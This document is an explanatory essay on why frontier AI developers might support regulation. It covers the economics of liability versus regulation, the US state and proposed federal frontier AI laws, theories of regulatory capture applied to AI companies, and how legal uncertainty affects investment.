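# Why frontier AI developers might favour regulation: liability, predictable rules and regulatory capture

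## What liability and regulation mean for a frontier AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, puts those three clearly in the lead, and adds that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models. Legislatures need a more precise definition, and they usually base it on the amount of computation used in training and the company's revenue.

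Several frontier AI developers have asked for regulation, although companies in most industries resist new rules, which cost them money and slow them down. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a licensing agency to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI law before the governor signed it. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examined provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. These developers asked for rules on AI models rather than on how customers use them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), advocates of rules on models argue that such rules concentrate the compliance burden on developers and leave users freer. The developers therefore appear to be asking for rules that would place this burden on themselves.

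Observers have offered five explanations for why frontier AI developers might favour regulation. The first is that developers want to shut out competitors, since a large company can easily afford a testing programme that could bankrupt a start-up. That would be a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. The second is that a company selling one product everywhere wants one stable set of rules instead of different rules in each state. The third is that regulation can limit lawsuits, if obeying the rules protects a company that someone later sues. The fourth is that developers may want the law to make their rivals bear the same safety costs that they already bear. The fifth is that they back weak laws now to prevent stronger ones later. Several of these explanations could be true of the same company.

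### Rules before harm, lawsuits after it

Suppose a criminal gang uses a developer's model to find a flaw in a hospital network's software and write code to exploit it. The hospitals close for two weeks and lose $400 million.

With regulation, a legislature or an agency sets rules in advance, and the developer must follow them whether or not anyone ever gets hurt. The lightest kind, a disclosure rule, would require the developer to publish how it checks its models for hacking ability. A testing rule would require it to run particular checks, and an audit rule would have an outsider confirm that it had run them. Under licensing, the developer could not release a model until an official approved it.

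Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and a court normally enforces it afterwards, when the victim sues. Nobody tells the developer which tests to run, so it has to guess what an accident would cost and decide how much care that justifies.

The kind of liability determines what the hospitals must prove. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the hospitals might try to show that it skipped a test that its competitors run and that would have caught the problem. The developer will answer that the criminals caused the loss. Under strict liability, the developer pays however much care it took. American courts apply strict liability only in a short list of cases, such as blasting with explosives and some defective products.

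Legislatures can change the hospitals' chances in other ways. A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. For example, if the developer passes an annual audit, the hospitals might be able to sue it only for deliberate wrongdoing. A compliance defence lets the developer argue in court that it obeyed the applicable regulation. If a statute makes that defence complete, proving compliance defeats the hospitals' claim. Without such a statute, US courts ordinarily treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find the developer negligent.

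Under preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same matter. If Congress passed its own testing rule with a broad preemption clause, it would displace California's testing rule and might also displace the state negligence law behind the hospitals' claim. A savings clause guards against this by listing the existing laws or rights to sue that a new statute leaves in place.

A developer that asks for "regulation" could be asking for very different things. A disclosure duty with a savings clause adds compliance costs and leaves the company as exposed to lawsuits as before. If the same duty came with a complete compliance defence, meeting it would protect the company from those lawsuits, which could be worth far more than the cost of complying.

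### Shavell's comparison

The standard account of when to use which comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, who set it out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and in a formal model of the same year. The core of the argument fits in two expressions. A company spends *x* on care, and the chance *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h* falls as *x* rises. Society does best when the company minimises

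*x + p(x) · h*

Under strict liability, a company with assets *y* that expects victims to sue with probability *q* will minimise

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

If a company is certain to be sued for any harm it causes and can pay in full, the damages it expects to pay equal the harm it expects to cause. Liability then leads it to take the right amount of care, without any official having to understand the technology. If a suit is uncertain, or the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company spends too little on preventing harm.

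In the hospital example, if $3 million of extra testing would cut the chance of the attack from 2% to 1%, it would prevent $4 million of expected harm and be worth doing. But a developer that expects to be sued after only half of such attacks would save just $2 million in expected liability, so it would skip the testing. A regulator could require the testing, but one that doesn't know each company's risk has to set a single standard, which will be too strict for some companies and too lax for others.

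Shavell drew four considerations from this: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether a suit is likely, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when the company knows more than officials do. This is fairly true of frontier AI, because the developer trains the model, tests it and sees how customers use it. The advantage is smaller for rare disasters, which nobody knows much about, and for subjects such as weapons, where a government may know more than any company. It also shrinks when the law requires developers to disclose what they know, which is most of what the new statutes do.

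Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to prefer regulation to liability when the potential harm is large enough. The largest developers could pay $400 million in damages, but none could pay for the harm caused by a pandemic. For harm on that scale they are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award.

The case for regulation is also stronger when injurers are unlikely to be sued, because the harm is hard to trace, takes years to appear, or is spread thinly across many people. The hospitals may never learn which model the gang used, or that it used one at all. If the gang ran a downloaded model on its own machines, no company has a log of the conversation.

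Liability is normally cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. That argument seems weak for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers to inspect, and a trial over why a model wrote a particular piece of code would need many expert witnesses.

Together, the four considerations make a good case for regulating catastrophic risks and for leaving to the courts losses that can be traced to a company able to pay for them. Shavell expected most dangerous activities to need both regulation and liability. He also argued that complying with regulation should not automatically protect a company from liability, because a company that is safe from suit once it meets the standard has no reason to do more, even when it knows that further precautions would cost little. His analysis therefore supports a developer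 that asks for regulation in addition to liability, but one that wants regulation to replace liability needs a further argument.

### The rules in December 2026

The binding American laws written for frontier developers come from three states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, California's SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it protects whistleblowers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York followed on 19 December with the RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it closer to California's text, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and became the first state to require an outside audit, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reported.

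The central duty is much the same in all three. A large developer must write and publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and the state can penalise it for breaking the law. The developer writes most of its own standard, which is one way to deal with the regulator's lack of knowledge.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
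|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of company under the main duties | Over $500 million annual revenue | Over $500 million annual revenue | Over $500 million annual revenue | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, plus six-monthly assessments of the very largest |
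| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Private lawsuits under the statute | No express bar; whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | Barred | Barred | No clause on suits against developers |

All four also apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. For Illinois, the revenue figure comes from McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the reporting deadline from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Amendments to SB 53 cut California's penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.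 Only California's law is in force so far; New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois laws expressly deny a private right of action, which would let an ordinary person or company sue over a breach of the statute. California's law has no such clause, though only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalties. A bar on private suits is much narrower than a safe harbour. The hospitals could not sue the developer for violating SB 315, but they could ordinarily still sue it for negligence.

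They would probably need to, because their loss is too small for these statutes to cover. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Its clause on helping someone build a weapon covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The federal bill adds cyber weapons to that list and keeps the $1 billion threshold.

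That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model and to report critical incidents. Large developers would also need a framework and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. A third tier, companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework itself is adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a similar weighing to the one courts do in negligence cases after harm has occurred.

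The bill's other large addition is rulemaking. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, pointed out that the Illinois law does not explicitly grant power to write detailed rules, and that developers will pay their own auditors, who will compete to cause the least trouble. He also noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law by publishing a bare, general framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. The FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce official 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators. Developers would still choose and hire their evaluators, so evaluators would still face some pressure to be lenient.

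The bill's penalties mostly apply to procedural violations, such as failing to hire an evaluator or refusing it access. Later regulations would set out when a developer must act on an evaluator's advice. But if a catastrophic risk is imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days. Defying such an order could bring fines of $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison.

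Even this severe power would give developers some protection, because it comes with a hearing and court review and would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to halt a model on that ground. Bullock recounts that in June 2026 the administration used export controls, with no such process, to keep foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone.

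The bill gives licensed evaluators, but not developers, a near-complete safe harbour from liability. Victims could sue evaluators only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting), and would leave in place generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Negligence law seems to be one of these. But the bill never mentions negligence suits by name, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" for medical devices also barred certain injury suits. A clause explicitly preserving negligence suits would remove the doubt.

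The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than that of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft it grew out of, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft would have displaced, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed it as written, because that phrase would probably reach well beyond the three frontier laws. He said he would accept a one-to-one trade of state transparency, audit and reporting rules for federal ones. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that trade, but its preemption does not expire. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

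Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which the legislative tracker LegiScan lists on its *US HB9925* page as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee session on the bill in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

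## The view that developers want regulation to keep competitors out

Critics suspect that large developers ask for rules because a safety law burdens a young competitor far more than a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

### Regulation as something an industry buys

The suspicion is much older than AI. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was arguing against the common assumption that governments regulate to protect the public. He treated regulation as something an industry obtains from politicians, who can compel people, in exchange for the votes and money they need to stay in office.

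Stigler thought that an industry would usually prefer control over who may enter the business to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His example was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if new refineries could not have claimed some of it.

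He found that regulators restricted entry in several industries. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938. The number of licensed interstate motor carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, although trucks were carrying far more freight and thousands of truckers applied for a licence every year.

Industries also seek rules that restrict substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds, although they presumably damaged the road at least as much.

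Voters may put up with a rule that benefits a few companies at their expense because each voter loses very little. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year and gives five companies $100 million each. Few customers would spend an evening studying the rule to save $5, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists. Five companies can also agree on what to ask for more easily than 100 million people can. This reasoning seems to apply to frontier AI, which has few leading developers and a very large number of users.

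Stigler put the case too strongly, according to a later essay in ProMarket, an online magazine about competition and regulation. Some of his evidence was weak. When he tried to explain why some states licensed barbers, dentists and other occupations earlier than others, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. When he compared state limits on truck weights, he found that the railways' interests mattered, but so did road quality, which an official trying to serve the public would have considered. The phrase "regulatory capture" has since become attached to his article, but he never used it there, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

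Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, amended the theory in 1976. In his model a politician sets the regulated price *p* to win as much political support *M* as possible:

*maximise M(p, π(p))*

The politician's support rises with the industry's profit *π* but falls as the price rises, because voters are also customers. The politician will never give the industry the full monopoly price. Profit peaks at that price, so a small cut barely reduces profit but still pleases voters. Capture is therefore partial, and the industry earns more than it would in open competition but less than it would at the monopoly price.

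In an essay for ProMarket (2021), Peltzman recalled seeing the limits of an industry's power first-hand. In 1971 he was on the staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which wanted more competition in trucking and rail freight. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the officials to kill the plan, because truckers and their union had frightened members of Congress in most districts. A few years later, with inflation rising and the railways losing billions, President Ford asked for a deregulation bill within 18 months. Congress enacted every item on the 1971 agenda within five years.

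In the same essay Peltzman conceded that the theory has trouble explaining how regulation begins. Industries resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s, and gained influence once the rules existed. Crandall, in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation* (1986), likewise found the work of Stigler and Peltzman not particularly helpful for predicting where new regulation will succeed. This weakness matters for frontier AI because the laws are new. The theory is more useful for predicting what happens once a law exists, for example when a Commerce Department official has to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the developers know more about the subject than anyone else involved.

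### Bootleggers and Baptists

An industry that wants protection needs a better public argument than its own profits. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) suggests where that argument comes from. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and expected companies to welcome his attempts to get rid of the costly ones, but some were afraid he would succeed.

He compared them to the supporters of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists make the moral case for such laws. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them too, because they profit when their competitors have to close. Regulators are also content, because a rule that closes every bar is easy to enforce.

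The two groups need not conspire, and the Baptists can be sincere. They can also be right, because the bootleggers' profits do not affect whether Sunday drinking is harmful. Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). It is even cruder when applied to AI, because the same company may play both parts. A developer's researchers may believe their warnings while its shareholders could profit from the resulting rules.

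### How a costly rule can raise a company's profit

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. The paper models a market with one dominant company and a fringe of small ones. Each small company keeps producing until the cost of one more unit, its marginal cost, equals the market price. A rule that raises this cost makes the small companies produce less, so the market price rises, and the dominant company receives the higher price on everything it sells.

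The dominant company gains if, at its current output, the price rises by more than its own average cost:

*Δp > ΔAC*

The price rise depends on how buyers and small sellers react. In the simplest version it is

*Δp = ΔMC · S′ / (S′ + D′)*

where *ΔMC* is the increase in the small companies' marginal cost, *S′* is how much more they would supply if the price rose by a dollar, and *D′* is how much less customers would buy.

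Suppose a rule adds $3 a unit to the small companies' marginal cost and $1 a unit to the dominant company's average cost. If customers and the small companies are equally responsive to price (*S′* and *D′* are equal), the price rises by $1.50, half of the $3. The dominant company then gains 50 cents a unit after its own $1 cost. But if customers are three times as responsive as the small companies, the price rises by only 75 cents and the dominant company loses 25 cents a unit.

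Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman added that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

Using regulation to keep competitors out fails if customers can easily switch to a product the rules don't cover. An American developer that secured expensive rules binding only American companies would gain little if its customers could move to a free model from China. A developer following this strategy would therefore want the rules to cover such models too.

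AI safety rules also differ from the textbook case in the kind of cost they impose. Writing a safety framework, building a testing programme and paying an auditor are largely fixed costs, which a company pays whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Their burden depends heavily on size, as an illustrative compliance cost of $50 million shows:

| | Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
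|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $20 billion | $50 million | 0.25% |
| Small developer | $500 million | $50 million | 10% |

Because a fixed cost does not make each additional unit more expensive to produce, it raises prices only indirectly, by driving a competitor out or deterring one from entering. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a company can profit from a rule that imposes such a cost even if the rule raises its own costs as much as its rivals', or more.

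In another example with invented figures, three identical companies each earn $225 million a year before fixed costs of $180 million, leaving a profit of $45 million. If there were only two companies, each would earn $400 million before fixed costs, because they would share sales with fewer rivals and face less pressure to cut prices. A new rule then adds $50 million a year to every company's fixed costs, bringing them to $230 million. All three companies would lose $5 million a year, so one leaves the market. The remaining two each make a profit of $170 million a year, almost four times what they made before the rule.

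Hviid and Olczak argued that the company that pushed for the rule would be the one to stay, since it would have done better to keep quiet if it had been planning to leave. This argument works better for two companies than for three, because with three the remaining rivals must still work out which of them will leave. Investors may also fund a company's losses for years in the hope of a larger return, as many AI investors do, which makes a rival harder to drive out with a $50 million bill.

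### The cotton dust test

For a time, US regulation of cotton dust seemed to be a real example of the theory, in which a costly rule made the companies paying for it richer. Breathing the dust in textile mills can cause byssinosis, a lung disease. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration tightened its limit on the dust in 1978. The industry challenged the standard, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981.

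Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, used an event study to estimate how investors expected the standard to affect profits. An event study compares a company's share returns with the returns that movements in the wider market would predict, and treats any difference, the "abnormal" return, as investors' response to the event. According to Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, the study covered monthly returns for 14 textile firms over a twelve-month period around 1980, when the standard took effect. Maloney and McCormick found positive abnormal returns for makers of both cotton and man-made fibres, consistent with investors expecting the standard to raise profits.

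Four years later Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, reached nearly the opposite result. They examined daily returns around 17 events in the standard's development, which made it easier than with monthly returns to separate reactions to the standard from other news. No single event moved share prices by a statistically significant amount. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the standard to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected. The best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23% of their market value, and they found no advantage for larger firms.

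Their study is more persuasive than the other because it covered more events and used finer data. It also fits the industry's behaviour better, since companies that expected to profit from a standard would have had little reason to fight it all the way to the Supreme Court.

Feroz and colleagues studied company accounts for 1974 to 1991. They found that the surviving textile firms became more efficient after 1981 and that smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the cost. Both findings fit the theory, but the number of firms fell throughout the period, including before the standard took effect, and imports were growing. The efficiency gains could also have come from new machinery, because mills largely met the standard by buying modern equipment, which can make a mill more productive even if no competitor closes.

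Viscusi (1985), in *Cotton Dust Regulation*, concluded that the standard improved workers' health, as its supporters wanted, and cost much less than anyone had anticipated, though still far more than he thought the improvement was worth. So the case gives some support to the idea that small firms suffer more from a costly rule, but it is poor evidence that large firms benefit overall and no evidence that they arranged that outcome.

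### The charge against AI companies

Critics began applying these ideas to AI developers in 2023, soon after Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the Senate. That June, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, borrowed Yandle's terms in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used "Baptists" for people who sincerely feared AI and "bootleggers" for chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competitors.

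That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", and so were spreading fear that AI would cause human extinction. At almost the same time, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

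Both men were worried about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Stigler used margarine as his example of a substitute that an industry, in this case butter producers, would like the state to suppress. Open-weight models are the closest equivalent in AI. A developer that charges for access to its model has an obvious reason to dislike a rival that gives one away.

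In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made this charge against Anthropic. He was responding on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, described his fears about the progress of AI. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups.

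A month later, a draft executive order on state AI laws used similar language. The draft, dated 19 November and released in full by the publication Transformer, attributed laws such as those in California and Colorado to "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", and described SB 53 as "complex and burdensome". It proposed a federal task force solely to challenge state AI laws, mostly in court, and would have withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

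The critics who make this accusation also have commercial interests. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and Meta was then giving away the weights of its Llama models. As Transformer pointed out, the draft order's argument that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce closely resembled one that Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. Andreessen's firm might profit from the absence of regulation, so his warnings deserve some suspicion if Anthropic's do because it might profit from regulation. But these motives don't settle whether either argument is right.

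A more careful version of the charge applies even if developers are sincere. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argued that laws written for one technology tend to entrench the companies that already lead it. The benefits of a badly designed rule go to a few well-organised companies while the costs are spread thinly, so the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as the existing rules on negligence, fraud and contracts, so that there would be no AI statute for the industry to capture. But this approach also gives up regulation's advantages over lawsuits when a harm is too large for the company to pay for or too hard to trace.

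### The companies' reply

The companies have mostly replied that the rules exempt smaller companies. In a statement published a week after Sacks's post, Amodei noted that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers.

Altman had anticipated the charge in May 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that regulatory capture is bad and that rules should exempt models below a capability threshold. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments.

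The exemption is a good answer to Sacks's claim about start-ups. Under any of the three state laws, the small developer in the example above would be exempt from the main duties because its revenue does not exceed $500 million. Its large competitor would have to comply, so if anything, such a law gives small companies a slight advantage.

Amodei's point about customers is weaker. Most start-ups that buy access to Anthropic's model build products with it and do not train frontier models of their own. In Stigler's terms they are complements, and he observed that butter producers want to suppress margarine but encourage the production of bread. A company could therefore support the start-ups that buy from it and still want to exclude the few that compete with it.

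Exemptions can also stop protecting competitors. Ball (2025) warned in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that, as the technology advances, a fixed threshold for frontier models will cover many more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. The state laws' revenue test protects these firms only while they stay small. Large developers have most reason to fear competitors that are growing quickly, and those companies would take on the full set of duties as soon as their revenue passed the limit. If the duties cost $50 million, a company with $501 million in revenue would have to spend about a tenth of it on compliance. Actual costs may be far lower, and any company training models on this scale already has to spend much more on computing.

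A legislature may also exempt small companies because they have voters and sympathisers in every district, regardless of what large developers want. Stigler noticed that small companies often do better in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. The exemption in SB 53 is therefore better evidence of what California would pass than of what Anthropic wanted, though Anthropic endorsed the bill with the exemption in it.

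### What the view predicts

If large developers want regulation mainly to keep competitors out, they should prefer rules with high fixed costs, such as compulsory testing programmes and yearly audits, and want those rules to apply to small companies too. They should resist fees that rise with sales, since the largest company would pay the most.

If developers want regulation to keep competitors out, they should especially favour licensing. Licensing lets officials refuse newcomers, as the Civil Aeronautics Board refused new airlines, and each refusal benefits companies that already have a licence. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal fits this prediction much better than SB 53 does, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

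On this view, large developers that sell access to their models would also favour limits on open-weight models. They could seek an outright ban, or a duty that the publisher of a downloadable model cannot meet, such as monitoring everyone who uses it. Without such limits, customers could avoid higher prices by switching to a free model, and the strategy that Salop and Scheffman described would fail.

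An incumbent that wants to keep competitors out should prefer regulation to liability. Lawsuits are less useful for this purpose because a small company is more likely than a large one to be judgment-proof, meaning it lacks the assets to pay damages.

Some of these predictions would also hold for a developer that feared a catastrophe. Such a developer might want licensing so that an official could stop a dangerous model before its release. It might also want limits on open weights because, as Ball notes, people who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with very little computing power. Support for either policy therefore cannot show which motive a developer has. There would be stronger evidence that it wanted to keep competitors out if it pressed for a rule that burdened weaker competitors and did little for safety, such as a licence requirement for models far less capable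 than its own.

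## The view that developers want one stable set of rules

A developer might support a costly rule that doesn't hurt its competitors, simply because it wants to know what rules it will have to follow. Training a frontier model takes months, and the data centres behind it have to earn money for years. If a legislature changes the testing requirements halfway through a project, the company may have to repeat work or postpone a release. It could reasonably prefer a strict law that it can plan for to a lenient one that might soon change.

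Developers complain about several kinds of unpredictability, each with a different solution. One is a patchwork of laws, where different state or national rules apply to the same product at the same time. A developer sells essentially the same model in all fifty states, so it has to satisfy every state that legislates and guess which will be next. A federal law that preempts state laws would solve this problem.

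That federal law could still be vague. If it required "appropriate" safeguards, a developer would learn what the word meant only when an official or a judge applied it. To make the requirement clear, a legislature or an agency would have to spell it out in detail.

Officials can also surprise a company by using discretionary powers, for example by restricting exports of a model or cancelling a contract. Uniform and detailed safety rules will not prevent this if the power comes from another law. A company that fears such action needs deadlines, hearings and court review of the decision.

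### Does uncertainty deter investment?

Companies often claim that legal uncertainty deters investment. Economists usually analyse this claim with the theory of option value, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). If a company cannot recover its money after investing but can choose when to invest, waiting has value because the company may learn something that saves it from a mistake.

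Suppose a developer is considering a project that costs $10 billion. Next year Congress will choose between a lenient law, under which the project returns $16 billion, and a strict one, under which it returns $6 billion. Both are equally likely. In billions of dollars, investing now is worth on average

*½ × 16 + ½ × 6 − 10 = 1*

If the developer waits a year, it will invest only if the law turns out to be lenient. Half the time it gains $6 billion, and otherwise it loses nothing. Discounted at 10%, waiting is worth

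*½ × (16 − 10) / 1.1 ≈ 2.7*

So the developer should wait. Suppose instead that Congress passes a compromise law today that guarantees the project a return of $11 billion, the average of $16 billion and $6 billion. The project is again worth $1 billion, and the developer has no reason to delay. Certainty brings the investment forward without making the developer richer. A risk-neutral developer, which cares only about average returns, would rather keep the uncertainty and wait. Waiting becomes even more attractive if the gap between returns under the two laws is wider. With returns of $20 billion and $2 billion, the average is the same, but waiting is worth about $4.5 billion.

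The developer waits almost entirely because of the strict law. It would invest at once if the return under that law were about $9.5 billion instead of $6 billion. Congress would have to raise the return under the lenient law from $16 billion to $54 billion to get the same result. The economist Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in 1983. The principle is a reason to be careful with corporate complaints about uncertainty, because a company worried mostly about the worst law it might face can easily present a request for weaker rules as a request for clarity.

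Uncertainty hurts the developer much more if, for example, it is in a race that it would lose by waiting a year. It then has to invest now, for an average gain of $1 billion. If Congress announced its choice today, the developer could invest only under the lenient law, for an average gain of $3 billion. Not knowing the law therefore costs it $2 billion, compared with about $0.3 billion for a developer that can wait.

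When emergency funding is expensive, a developer may prefer a known, stricter-than-average law to uncertainty about which law will pass. Suppose the strict law would leave the developer short of cash, and emergency funding would cost it an extra $3 billion. If it must decide before it knows which law will pass, it now expects to lose $0.5 billion by investing, so it drops the project. It would go ahead under a law that was certain to give it $10.5 billion, even though that law is stricter than the average of the other two.

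Duplicate compliance work costs a developer money even when it knows every rule. If ten states each require their own $20 million test, the developer pays $200 million. A single federal test that replaced them could cost $60 million, three times as much as any one state's, and still save the developer $140 million.

A race is the most plausible of these conditions for frontier AI, since a developer that paused for a year would fall far behind. But developers in a race keep investing, and AI developers have kept training and releasing models while Congress argues. Uncertainty therefore probably leads them to waste preparation more than to abandon projects. Finance should matter more to OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside investors, than to Google, which can pay for a mistake out of its advertising profits.

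### How vague standards affect care and profit

Craswell and Calfee (1984) argued in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* that a vague law can make companies either overcautious or careless. They published a formal model in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

Their result follows from adding one term to Shavell's *x + p(x) · h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If *v(x)* is the chance that a court would find the company negligent after an accident, the company minimises

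*x + v(x) · p(x) · h*

Taking more care makes an accident less likely, but the company receives only part of that benefit, because it might have escaped liability for the accident anyway. This encourages too little care. More care also makes a court less likely to hold the company liable for the accidents that still happen, which encourages too much care.

For example, suppose a developer's precautions leave an expected harm of $4 million, and a court would find it negligent 60% of the time. Its expected damages are $2.4 million. Another $1 million of testing would cut the expected harm to $3 million, so the testing breaks even for society. If it also cuts the chance of a negligence finding to 40%, expected damages fall to $1.2 million. The developer then saves $1.2 million by spending $1 million, and would do so even if the testing prevented slightly less than $1 million of harm. But if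 the chance falls only to 55%, the developer saves $0.75 million and skips the testing.

Which effect is larger depends partly on how vague the law is. When a company knows roughly what the law requires, a little extra care greatly improves its chances in court, so it tends to take too much. When verdicts are close to random, extra care hardly changes the odds, so the company tends to take too little. However, if a negligent company pays only for the additional harm caused by its shortfall in care, it has no reason to overdo precautions, because a slight shortfall costs it almost nothing.

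Craswell and Calfee studied how much care companies take. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov asked whether vague rules make companies worse off, and found that they do if regulators pursue the worst violations first or punish them more heavily. Vagueness makes a company more likely both to pass easily and to fail badly. Failing badly hurts the company more than barely failing, but passing easily earns it no more than barely passing, so the greater chance of an easy pass doesn't make up for the greater chance of a bad failure.

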